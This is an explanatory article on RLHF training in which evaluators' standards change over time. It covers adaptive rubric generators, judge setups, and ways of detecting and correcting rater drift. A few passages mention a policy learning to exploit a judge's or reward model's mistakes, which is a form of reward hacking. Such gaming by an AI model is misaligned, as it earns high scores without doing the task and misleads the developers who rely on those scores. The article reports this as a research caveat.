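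Ji and Chen tested the method against a reward model fitted directly to the scores. Comparisons gave better results in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, but slightly worse results in one game with feedback from all 50 people. Combining the outputs of all 50 people's reward models fixed this and gave the best results overall. Performance also dropped when Ji and Chen compared clips from any point in the session instead of from the same five seconds, as one would expect if standards had shifted.

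Developers could also try to filter out inconsistent feedback. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) describes a method that tolerates up to 40% wrong feedback if it has a small set of correct feedback to learn from. The experiments used symmetric noise, in which praise and criticism are equally likely to be wrong. When a trainer becomes stricter, however, the feedback changes mostly from praise to criticism. A filter trained on early feedback might discard the new criticism as a mistake, and the learner would then never learn the higher standard.

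### From small robots to language models

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first methods to resemble current practice, because it learned a model of human scores and trained the policy on that model. But the TurtleBot's sudden reversal is unlikely in a language model, because developers usually fit reward models to so many judgments that one more makes little difference. They also mostly collect comparisons, which have no equivalent of a weaker reward. The greater risk is the slower distortion from pooling absolute scores from different stages of training.

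The intended reversal, however, is very common. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the insight behind COACH applies beyond human feedback, and GRPO is a good example. GRPO's moving average can turn a summary's reward into a punishment without any rater becoming stricter. GRPO also prevents one kind of aimless punishment because it ignores groups of equally poor summaries.

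It doesn't prevent the softmax problem when the scores in a group differ. Language models use softmax to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for what happens when training makes a token less likely. The preference for each alternative rises in proportion to

π(penalised token) × π(alternative)

so the alternatives that were already likely gain the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same for negative updates in GRPO. The effect doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple statistical classifier with no neural network, so the example with three actions is a fair guide to the direction of the effect, though not to its size.

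Penalties can work against raters who have just started to demand something new. Suppose they begin to require correct citations from a model that almost never cites anything. Its first attempts are clumsy, and raters score them below its usual polished summaries without sources. *SPS* (2026) explains that penalising an unlikely token barely changes that token's probability but makes the dominant token even more likely. The model would then become more likely to write the unsourced summaries that raters want to discourage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that a badly placed penalty can also affect the model's answers to other prompts.

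According to *ExPO* (2025), lowering the probability of bad answers is ineffective on its own unless the model is already likely to give good ones. Marking down summaries without sources should therefore work better if the model already writes some well-sourced summaries and raters score those higher in the same round of training.

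## What happened when evaluators were made to adapt during training?

Researchers have begun to change the standard deliberately during training and compare the results with training under a fixed standard. The evaluators in these experiments are language models, so the results don't show whether human raters become stricter or how reliably they would apply a new standard. The experiments do help show how a changing standard affects a learner, because the researchers control when it changes and can train a similar policy without the change.

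Policies often did better with changing rubrics than with fixed ones, although most of the setups compared also differed in other ways. In a typical experiment, a rubric generator model writes the criteria for each prompt, and a judge model checks the policy's answers against them. The judge usually stays fixed, so changes in the standard come from the rubrics.

### Training a rubric generator alongside the policy

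In Ding and colleagues' EvoRubrics method, the policy and the rubric generator both learn at every training step. They start from the same language model, but each has its own small set of adjustable weights. The policy writes four answers to a health question, and the generator writes four rubrics from the question alone. The judge scores every answer against every rubric, which gives 16 scores. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

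A rubric's reward is the average of four measures:

- how far apart it places the four answers, measured by the standard deviation of their scores
- how much its criteria differ from each other in meaning
- how closely it resembles a rubric that experts wrote for the same question
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to the experts' rubric, when the policy uses the generated rubric to revise them

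GRPO then updates both the policy and the generator. The rubrics change with the policy mainly because of the first measure, which is 0.22 if the four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but zero if they all score 0.8. Once the policy satisfies the usual criteria, the generator can get a higher reward by writing criteria that some answers still miss.

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with expert rubrics. They tested it on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 harder HealthBench questions; on RaR-Medicine, another set of medical questions; and on FollowBench, which measures how often a model meets every requirement in an instruction.

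| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.62 | 15.14 | 47.76 |
| Imitation of a larger model's answers | 13.04 | 12.35 | 38.76 |
| Imitation, then fixed expert rubrics | 15.82 | 11.41 | 32.50 |
| Imitation, then EvoRubrics | 20.80 | 16.36 | 53.92 |
| Imitation, then EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 18.85 | 11.32 | 34.47 |

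On HealthBench Hard, the policy trained on EvoRubrics' changing rubrics beat the one trained on fixed expert rubrics by 5 points. The result is notable for the curriculum view because the benchmark also grades with expert rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, the lead was only 2.5 points (22.97 against 20.47).

Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of the difference could be luck. They also used the same judge in training and in evaluation, which could inflate the score of a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The policy trained with fixed rubrics could have learned to do the same, so it is unclear whether this favoured either method. Training the larger model took 60.5 hours with EvoRubrics and 33.9 with fixed rubrics.

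The experiment also avoids the most obvious kind of inconsistent reward. Training went through the questions only once, so the policy was never graded on the same question with both an old rubric and a new one. Within each update, the judge scored all four answers against the same four rubrics.

The last row of the table shows the results without expert rubrics. In this version, the generator earns no reward for resembling an expert's rubric, and the judge uses the generated rubric itself to measure whether revised answers have improved. The policy still beat the one with fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard, but it scored below the base model on the other two tests.

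Rubrics drifting away from what experts want can explain at most part of this fall, because the imitation stage had already caused about two-thirds of the drop on FollowBench and three-quarters of the drop on RaR-Medicine. Expert rubrics seem to have helped EvoRubrics keep the policy's other abilities, but without them the policy ended up about as low as the one trained with fixed expert rubrics.

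### Why it is not enough to tell answers apart

A rubric can separate answers without giving the better ones higher scores. Ding and colleagues include a rubric that their generator wrote during training for a question about severe throat swelling. It subtracts 6 points for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific medical signs, but adds 8 for giving examples of warning signs. Averaging over four rubrics may dilute such mistakes, but a reward for spreading out the scores doesn't discourage them.

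*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* trains a generator to read eight answers from the current policy and write yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The generator's reward for telling answers apart is the weighted average of the criteria's variances. Each variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that satisfy the criterion.

This reward stays the same if every yes becomes a no and every no becomes a yes, so a generator could earn the full reward while training the policy to write worse answers.

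DynamicRubric gets its direction from anchors, which are lists of seven answers to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst. The generator writes its criteria after reading the policy's answers but not the anchors. The judge then applies those criteria to the anchors as well. For each pair of anchors with ranks i and j, where i is the better rank and S is the score, the generator's reward includes

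log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) × 2^(i − 1))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The numerator is −0.47 if the better anchor leads by 0.5, −0.69 if the two tie and −0.97 if the better one trails by 0.5. The generator therefore receives the smallest penalty when its criteria reproduce the ranking. The denominator gives the most weight to the best answers and to close neighbours in the ranking. The comparison between first and second has full weight, and the one between sixth and seventh has 1/32 of that.

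The researchers then removed each reward in turn and measured how often the generator's rubrics picked out the best answer in six collections of ranked answers. The average was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the anchors and 52.7% without the reward for telling answers apart.

The anchors made surprisingly little difference. One likely reason is that the generator had other guidance. Its instructions require that a "yes" always mean the answer is good, and a language model has already learned roughly what a good answer looks like.

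The accuracy measure also favours the reward for telling answers apart, because it counts a tie for first place as a mistake. On JudgeBench, a collection of paired answers, the untrained generator was right only 36.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Ties probably explain much of this gap. A generator that learned only to break ties at random would score higher without judging quality any better.

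### When the evaluator falls behind the policy

Policies trained from Qwen3-8B with DynamicRubric did better than those trained with fixed rubrics. On AlpacaEval2, where a language model compares a policy's replies with reference replies, the DynamicRubric policy won 67.1% of the time and the fixed-rubric policy 58.5%. The DynamicRubric policy also scored higher on three other tests of open-ended conversation and writing. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the gap on AlpacaEval2 widened to 13 points, so the advantage did not depend on a single judge.

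This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the fixed rubrics from the prompts alone and had not been trained for the task. The DynamicRubric generator was much smaller, but it had been trained on ranked answers and could read the answers it was helping to score. The company behind WeChat has since used a DynamicRubric policy in its search service, after tests with users showed that it improved on the previous model. Those tests don't isolate the effect of adaptation either, because they did not include a policy trained on fixed rubrics.

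Another experiment comes closer to testing adaptation. After one round of training for both the generator and the policy, the researchers trained the policy again, once with the existing generator and once with a generator updated on the policy's new answers. The updated generator led to higher scores on all four tests. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since further training on the original policy's answers sometimes made the generator worse.

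However, the outdated generator still wrote new criteria based on the policy's latest answers, so it was not a fixed standard. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of retraining a generator that already adapts its rubrics to each set of answers.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and changing rubrics more directly in *LegalEvolver*. They trained a program to predict the applicable laws, charge and prison term in a criminal case. The program can search statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, and the rubrics score its search queries. For example, if someone borrows a phone and runs off with it, searching for the elements of fraud misses the central question. It is better to describe what happened and search for how theft differs from fraud.

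A language model writes the rubrics by comparing more and less successful attempts at the same case and proposing criteria that might explain the difference. Yang and colleagues keep a criterion only if it reliably favours the more successful attempt in other pairs they set aside. The rubrics then stay fixed while the policy trains. At the end of each round, the language model uses the new policy's attempts to propose new criteria, and the old criteria must pass the test again to be kept.

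Over three rounds, the policy with updated rubrics kept improving, while the policy with the original rubrics gained less and less. Both started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues show this comparison only as curves, which makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. Their final policy averaged 61.5 across all measures, compared with 59.9 for a policy rewarded for its predictions but not for its queries.

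Because the rubrics were fixed within each round, the policy faced only one set of criteria at a time. The reward also always depended partly on whether the final prediction was correct, so a change in the rubrics could alter how the policy searched without changing its ultimate objective. Raters of summaries or conversations usually have no correct answer to check against.

### Cases where adapting did not help

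Ding and colleagues also tried OnlineRubrics, a method that Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025. At each step, a powerful outside model compares pairs of answers, turns the differences into new criteria and adds them to a list. Qwen3-4B trained with this method scored 5.92 on HealthBench Hard, well below the 15.82 it scored with fixed rubrics and the base model's 12.62. Qwen3-8B scored 20.23, almost the same as its 20.47 with fixed rubrics.

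Ding and colleagues think criteria that accumulate in this way can make a policy overfit to the subject it trains on. That might explain poor results on other subjects, but not a low score on health questions. The smaller model's run may have gone wrong. It was a single run of a competing method, and RuscaRL, a method with fixed rubrics, also scored below 9 with both models. The OnlineRubrics result shows that changing the criteria doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it is only weak evidence that the method is harmful.

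Rubrics can also become worse at distinguishing between answers while the model that generates them is still being trained. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a schedule based on EvoLM, which alternates between 50 steps of policy training and 50 steps of rubric training. They tested it on the same 100 prompts at several points. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of the groups of answers had identical scores within the group. By step 1,000, that share had risen to 44%. The policy's average score on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

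The rubrics had improved in some respects, such as following the required format more often. But a well-written rubric can still fail to distinguish between the answers the policy now produces. A fixed schedule also spends time on rubric training when the rubrics are working, and on policy training when they are not.

### Changing the rubrics only when scores saturate

When a group of answers receives nearly equal scores, RACE, the method Chen and colleagues propose, checks how similar the answers are. If they are almost the same in wording and meaning, there may be nothing for a rubric to separate, so RACE leaves them out of the policy update. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for later use.

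The method switches to rubric training when a large share of groups, initially 40%, persistently receive high and nearly equal scores. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving. It also adjusts its thresholds during training so that the periods of policy and rubric training don't become too long or too short.

During rubric training, the generator writes new rubrics for the stored prompts, and the judge uses them to score the stored pairs. The reward for a new rubric is

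new gap / (old gap, or 0.05 if the old gap was smaller)

with limits of −1 and +1. Suppose the old rubric placed the better answer 0.10 ahead of the worse one. A new rubric that places it 0.08 ahead earns 0.8, and any lead of 0.10 or more earns 1. If the new rubric instead places it 0.05 behind, the reward is −0.5.

This formula discourages the generator from reversing the old rubric's ranking, which should limit harmful changes of criteria. But it can also preserve mistakes, because if the old rubric scored the wrong answer higher, the new one earns more reward by doing the same. When the old scores are equal, the ranking is arbitrary, although Chen and colleagues found near ties in only about 5% of the cases they checked.

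They compared the policies on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. The comparison includes RLCER, which trains one model to reason and write rubrics at the same time, and the method of Xu and colleagues, which alternates between training the rubric generator and training the judge on preference labels. Varying rubrics can make a model's updates noisier, so alternation helps by keeping one part fixed while the other learns. In this comparison, Xu and colleagues' generator stayed frozen while the policy trained, so their method was tested with rubrics from a trained generator but not with rubrics that adapt as the policy changes.

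| Source of the rubrics | Changes while the policy trains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 71.0 |
| Xu and colleagues' generator | None | 70.8 |
| RLCER | Continuous | 68.6 |
| EvoLM | On a fixed schedule | 71.3 |
| RACE | When scores saturate | 73.0 |

Continuous adaptation did worse than fixed rubrics here, while scheduled adaptation did only slightly better than GPT-4.1's rubrics. The timing of the changes seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced RACE's saturation trigger with equal periods of policy and rubric training, the average fell from 73.0 to 71.3, and with random periods it fell to 71.4.

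RACE's advantage is sensitive to its settings, though. Aiming for shorter training periods also lowered its average to 71.4, which removed nearly all of its lead over EvoLM. Changing how many groups it aimed to leave out of the policy updates had the same effect. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the figures for the other methods from earlier reports. All eight tests have definite answers, so they show little about whether the policy became better at open-ended writing.

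Adapting the rubrics with RACE kept saturation from getting much worse during policy training but did not eliminate it. In 24.5% of groups, every answer received the same score. In almost all of these groups, that score was at least 0.8 out of 1, which suggests that the criteria had become too easy. The share of groups with identical scores did not rise over time, but the average spread of scores within groups shrank slightly, from 0.073 to 0.064.

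### Higher standards, better criteria or a closer fit?

A uniformly stricter evaluator can't explain these gains. EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric, RACE and LegalEvolver all train the policy with GRPO, which ignores a change that lowers every score in a group by the same amount. Higher pass marks could still help, but none of the experiments raised them while keeping the rest of the rubric unchanged.

The generators also get no direct reward for being strict. In DynamicRubric, the reward for telling answers apart is highest when half the answers satisfy a criterion. If the policy were failing almost every criterion, the generator could receive more reward by writing easier ones. The criteria become more demanding only if the policy improves, much as a percentile schedule raises its threshold when a learner's recent results get better.

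In some of the published examples, the criteria became more detailed but not necessarily harder to meet. Chen and colleagues tracked RACE's rubrics for a problem about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. At step 50, the rubric already required the right answer, 144, and an explanation of why the rectangle should be a square. At step 350, it also included the substitution y = 24 − x and the formula A = 24x − x². A complete solution could satisfy both rubrics, but the later one gives the judge more specific steps to check when a solution is incomplete.

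The legal rubrics changed more. For sentencing, Yang and colleagues' early criteria focused on simple details such as the amount of money involved. Later criteria also covered the conduct, its outcome, and how often and when it happened. This is a change of criteria, since a query that scored well for naming the amount could later lose to one that covered more of the case.

If adaptation only produced better criteria, developers could train the generator first and then keep it fixed. EvoRubrics provides some support for this. Even a frozen, untrained generator led to better policies than the experts' rubrics did, so part of the gain did not come from adaptation. Ding and colleagues suggest that a policy learns more easily from rubrics written by the model it started from. Averaging over four rubrics may also have helped. Training the generator improved the results further, perhaps because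 its criteria became better in general or because they suited the policy at each stage.

As a general standard, the trained generator's rubrics were little better than guessing. In 1,147 comparisons from RubricBench, a test based on human preferences, the judge using them picked the preferred answer 51.9% of the time with Qwen3-4B, up from 48.9% before training. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is about 1.5 points. The version without expert rubrics reached 51.0% overall, but its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 53.8% on safety questions and fell from 54.0% to 45.2% on instruction-following. Ding and colleagues think the medical training questions shifted its criteria towards safety.

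An evaluator can also judge answers well in general but be poor at training a particular policy. On RewardBench2, a standard test of evaluators, an ordinary reward model scored 86.4 and the RACE generator 49.2. Yet the policy trained with the reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight tests, compared with 73.0 for the RACE policy. Xu and colleagues' frozen generator also beat RACE on RewardBench2, with 56.1, but led to a weaker policy. This is another reason for caution about the DynamicRubric ablation, which measured the evaluator's accuracy, not the quality of the policies it trained.

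Training a new policy from scratch with the final version of an adaptive generator would help separate the explanations. If the new policy learned as well as the original, the generator had probably learned better criteria that would have been useful all along. If it learned more slowly at first, the earlier criteria must have been better suited to an untrained policy.

The best explanation for the existing results is that the adapted evaluators' criteria fit the policy's current answers more closely. In one example from the DynamicRubric experiments, two answers estimated a hurricane's angular momentum. The untrained generator produced general criteria about whether each answer used the right formula, showed its steps and followed the required format. Both answers did, so they tied at 15 points. The trained generator's criteria covered how each answer had estimated the mass, radius and speed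 of rotation, and the better answer won by 53 to 24. The weaker answer had used an implausibly high speed, which the general criteria missed.

Showing an evaluator the whole group of answers was not enough to improve the policy reliably. When the same researchers did this with ordinary reward models, the policy improved from 35.2% to 41.9% on AlpacaEval2 with one model but got slightly worse with another. The generator also had to learn which differences to look for, and those differences changed as the policy improved. The legal experiment fits this explanation, since the original rubrics were useful at first and became less so as the policy's remaining mistakes changed.

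## What has to stay fixed while the standard rises?

A team that uses a language model as its evaluator can apply new criteria to thousands of old outputs overnight. Human raters are slower and more expensive, so a team that relies on them will want to keep the ratings it has already paid for. Whether it can do so depends on how the raters' standard has changed. The team can't tell that from new outputs alone, so it needs anchors that stay fixed through training.

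### Hiding old outputs among new ones

DynamicRubric used ranked answers to check its evaluator. A team can check human raters in a similar way by setting aside some early outputs, mixing them unlabeled into the new work at every stage, and having raters score them again. Examination boards use a related check when examiners mark on screen, mixing in scripts that senior examiners have already marked.

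*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used hidden repeats to study moral judgments. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and the researchers analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. To disguise the repeats, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

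Choosing between patients is very different from rating summaries, and nothing was improving between sessions. But repeating items within a session as well as between sessions is worth copying, because the within-session repeats measure ordinary inconsistency. If raters reverse 10% of their answers within an hour and 12% over two months, their standard has probably changed little. If they instead reverse 30% over two months, more than ordinary inconsistency is involved.

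The repeated outputs should also give raters enough to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater had scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In it, a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, which gives raters almost nothing to judge, so the team would learn little about their standard from those scores. The set should include outputs that differ in ways raters don't yet care about, such as whether a summary cites sources. Since nobody can predict every future demand, the team should also add a few recent outputs at each stage.

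Repeated summaries are harder to disguise than repeated lists of facts about patients. A rater who recognises a summary may repeat the old score to be consistent, so the team needs a set large enough that each rater rarely sees the same one. Old summaries may also look worse beside better new ones, as old synthetic voices did. The measurement still works because raters judge the new summaries alongside the same mix, and the team wants to know how strict they are in that setting.

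### Five summaries, scored twice

Suppose 20 raters give each of five summaries a score out of 10 in week one and again in week ten. The table shows the average scores for two possible outcomes, with the fall since week one in brackets.

| Summary | Week one | Week ten, change of level | Week ten, change of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: polished, no sources | 8.1 | 6.9 (1.2) | 5.5 (2.6) |
| B: clear, no sources | 7.0 | 5.2 (1.8) | 4.9 (2.1) |
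| C: clear, sources cited | 6.4 | 5.0 (1.4) | 6.3 (0.1) |
| D: clumsy, sources cited | 5.2 | 3.5 (1.7) | 4.7 (0.5) |
| E: inaccurate, no sources | 4.0 | 2.5 (1.5) | 1.7 (2.3) |

Scores fall by an average of 1.5 points in both cases, so a team that looked only at the average couldn't tell the two changes apart. After the change of level, all five summaries lose a similar number of points and keep their order. After the change of criteria, the summaries without sources lose 2.3 points on average, the sourced ones lose only 0.3, and C moves from third place to first.

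If individual ratings of a summary have a standard deviation of 1 point, chance alone gives each fall a standard deviation of √(2/20), or about 0.3. Chance could therefore explain the differences in the level column, but the 2-point gap between sourced and unsourced summaries in the last column is far too large to be due to chance.

Uneven drops in scores are a better sign that raters have adopted new criteria than changes in ranking are. Two summaries with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance, and two with very different scores can keep their order even after raters start to value something new. Outputs near the bottom of the scale are an exception because their scores have little room to fall.

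Teams that collect only comparisons can repeat those instead. They would see C overtake A, but not a uniform rise in strictness, which doesn't affect their reward model anyway.

A fixed opponent provides a partial check. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for its social chatbots. Before the public launch, raters compared several versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the win rate of Meta's model rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. Raters becoming stricter with both models can't explain this rise, but they could have started to prefer something Meta's model did well. Repeating an old comparison between two earlier versions would help rule that out.

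### After a change of level: correct the scores

If the repeated outputs' scores all fall by about the same amount, the team can keep its old ratings. The average drop, which we can call the stage's offset, is an estimate of how far the raters' standard has risen. In the example the offset is 1.5, so a new summary that scores 6.0 in week ten counts as 7.5 on the week-one scale. With this correction, the team can train one reward model on scores from both stages.

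The correction adds only 100 ratings per stage (five summaries rated 20 times each), which is 2% of the work if the team collects 5,000. The offset has a chance error of about √(2/100), or 0.14 points.

Subtracting each stage's average score would take even less work, but it would remove the learner's improvement along with the change in strictness. In the earlier example, the late summary was 2 points better but scored 1 point lower. Adding the offset of 3 restores the true gap, whereas subtracting each stage's average would make the early and late summaries look equally good.

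One offset for the whole team works only if the same mix of raters scores both stages. If a strict rater joins in week five, the team needs a separate offset for each rater, which requires more repeats. An offset also can't distinguish between summaries that a strict rater has all failed or scored at the bottom of the scale.

### After a change of criteria: rate again

No single offset can reconcile the two sets of scores after a change of criteria. If the team added 1.5 to every week-ten score, C would still rank above A in the new data and below it in the old. To use the new criterion, the team has to revise the old ratings to match it or rely on them less.

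Rating everything again is the most reliable remedy and the most expensive, but it may not be necessary. Suppose the only change is that raters now give extra credit for sources. Two summaries keep their old order if neither cites sources or if both cite them equally well. If 10% of week-one summaries cited sources and the team had paired them at random, only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the comparisons would include one summary with sources and one without. Raters could judge just those again. That won't be enough if raters have also changed how they weigh clarity against accuracy, so the team should re-rate a random sample of the other comparisons before trusting them.

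Asking a separate question about each quality makes later changes easier. If raters have scored clarity and accuracy separately, the team can add a question about sources and ask only that question about the old summaries. Nie and colleagues changed many of the questions for Meta's raters as new faults and features appeared, but always asked whether the chatbot had wrongly refused a request and whether its reply followed a repetitive template. However, each added question slows down rating, and the team still has to decide how to combine the answers.

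Old outputs also lose value as the policy changes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference data is most useful when it comes from a model closely related to the one in training. Going back to week-one summaries takes raters' time away from the kind of summary the policy writes now, so a team with a limited budget may prefer to collect new ratings and give the old ones less weight.

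### Giving old ratings less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They multiply each comparison's contribution to training by

γ^age

where age counts the time steps since the newest data, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps. In data covering 100 steps, the oldest comparisons keep only 0.6% of their weight.

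To test this, they took 10,000 pairs of answers and assigned each pair at random to one of 100 time steps. To simulate a sudden change of preferences, they used one reward model to label the pairs before a chosen step and another to label those after it. They measured how well the trained policy predicted the second model's choices. When the two models labelled most pairs differently and the change came late, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When they labelled 70% of pairs or fewer differently, discounted and ordinary training did about equally well in this test. Discounting also did no harm when preferences didn't change.

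Son and colleagues also tried a simpler fix in a separate test with gradually changing opinions. They added the time step to each prompt so that the model could in principle learn which preferences belonged to which period, but this barely improved on ordinary training.

The simulated changes were much larger than the effect of a new demand for sources, which could reorder only 18% of the comparisons in the earlier example. Discounting all comparisons by age would also discard valid information about clarity and accuracy, and it may require much more data. In Son and colleagues' mathematical guarantee, the upper limit on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the usual limit for unchanging preferences shrinks with the square root. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

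Later methods were designed to forget more selectively. *PEARL* (2026) addresses cases where only some users' preferences change. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. All the methods did much worse during the change, but *PEARL*'s average reward ended 3.6 points above that of a method that always chose the option it currently estimated to be best. A survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), raises the question of whether safety constraints should take priority over newer preferences. A team that discounts all its old data could weaken a safety rule that it never meant to change.

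### Combining data across rounds

Any gain from discounting older comparisons has to be weighed against the benefits of more data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy. The policy did best when they trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using only the latest batch, or a sample of constant size from all batches, worked less well.

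But a single larger reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the answers in all four rounds, so old and new labels followed the same standard. The experiment supports pooling when the standard is stable, or when a team has corrected for a change of level. It doesn't show what happens when the criteria change. Pooling also increases the compute needed to train the reward model each round. Over four equal rounds, the team processes ten batches instead of four.

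The right weight for old data depends on how much new data there is. In the earlier example, the share of raters who preferred the clear, unsourced summary to the sourced one fell from 80% to 30%. If each old label has weight w, the pooled data favours the sourced summary only when

w < (2/3) × (number of new labels / number of old labels)

With equal numbers of old and new labels, any weight below 0.67 on the old ones is enough. If there are nine old labels for every new one, the weight has to fall below 0.074. This helps explain why Son and colleagues found the largest gains when the change was recent. Right after the criteria change, even heavily discounted old labels can outweigh the new ones, and re-rating a few of them may work better than reducing the weight of all of them.

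Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting the policy from its original state was the most reliable. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover after exploiting errors in an earlier reward model. Restarting might also remove habits the policy had learned under raters' old criteria, though the experiment didn't test this. However, it requires repeating the policy's training every round and gives up some of the gains from continuing.

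### When a better criterion looks like noise

Some teams try to clean their data by giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the others. This could work against a rising standard, because the first raters to adopt a new criterion will disagree with everyone else.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent example, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method assumes that every comparison has one true answer. It estimates the answers from the raters' votes, estimates each rater's reliability from how often their votes match those answers, and uses the reliabilities to improve the estimated answers. It repeats this until the estimates settle, then drops comparisons that look like ties and gives the most weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

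The method improved most of the results Huang and colleagues report. For example, a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

Suppose five equally reliable raters compare the unsourced and sourced summaries, and one of them has started to value sources, so the vote is 4 to 1 for the unsourced summary. Huang and colleagues' formula gives this comparison 72% of the weight of a unanimous one, so the policy still learns to prefer the unsourced summary. If a second rater adopts the new criterion, the vote is 3 to 2 and the weight falls to 58%, or the method may treat the comparison as a tie and drop it. The label favours the sourced summary only once most raters have adopted the new criterion.

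The early adopters' reliability scores would also fall. Each rater's reliability score applies to all their comparisons, so the early adopters' votes would count for less even on accuracy, where their judgment may be as good as anyone's. Raters who join late might also score low, since Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in one dataset belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons.

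Huang and colleagues' experiments don't examine criteria that change over time, so this hazard is an inference from how the method works. The method also has advantages when dissent comes from carelessness. Hidden repeats can help distinguish careless raters from early adopters, because careless raters often contradict their own earlier answers while early adopters keep giving the same new one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect a rater who consistently applies an unusual interpretation of "helpful". If a rater disagrees with the others but is self-consistent, the team should ask what they are looking for before reducing their weight.

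Neither kind of agreement shows which criterion is better. The team has to choose one, write it into the instructions and record the date of the change. It can then estimate reliability separately before and after that date, although this leaves fewer comparisons for judging each rater.

### Harder tasks under the same standard

A team can also make training more demanding by giving the policy harder articles to summarize while raters keep the same standard. Suppose 95% of the policy's summaries of ordinary articles pass, but only half of its summaries of long technical articles do. Switching to the technical articles would restore as many informative groups as raising the pass mark until half the summaries of ordinary articles failed. A pass still means the same thing, so the old ratings remain valid without an offset or discount.

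Meta did something like this when it gave Llama 3 more complex prompts as the model improved, though its report doesn't compare this with raising the standard. In the more recent chatbot project, Nie and colleagues chose training prompts on which the model's replies earned low or widely varying scores, which directed training towards the model's weaknesses. But Meta also trained new reward models in each development cycle and changed some of the raters' questions, so the project isn't a clean example of a constant standard.

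Harder tasks take longer to rate, and the team has to find enough of them. Meta could draw on millions of conversations with users, which most teams can't. The policy may also remain only adequate on ordinary articles, where nearly every summary still passes. Training on harder articles doesn't teach the policy to cite sources if raters give no credit for citations, so adding a criterion still requires changing the standard.

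Keeping the same instructions also doesn't guarantee that raters will apply them the same way. If harder articles make errors common again, raters may start to excuse small ones, as the experiments with coloured dots suggested. The team would need its hidden repeats to detect this change.
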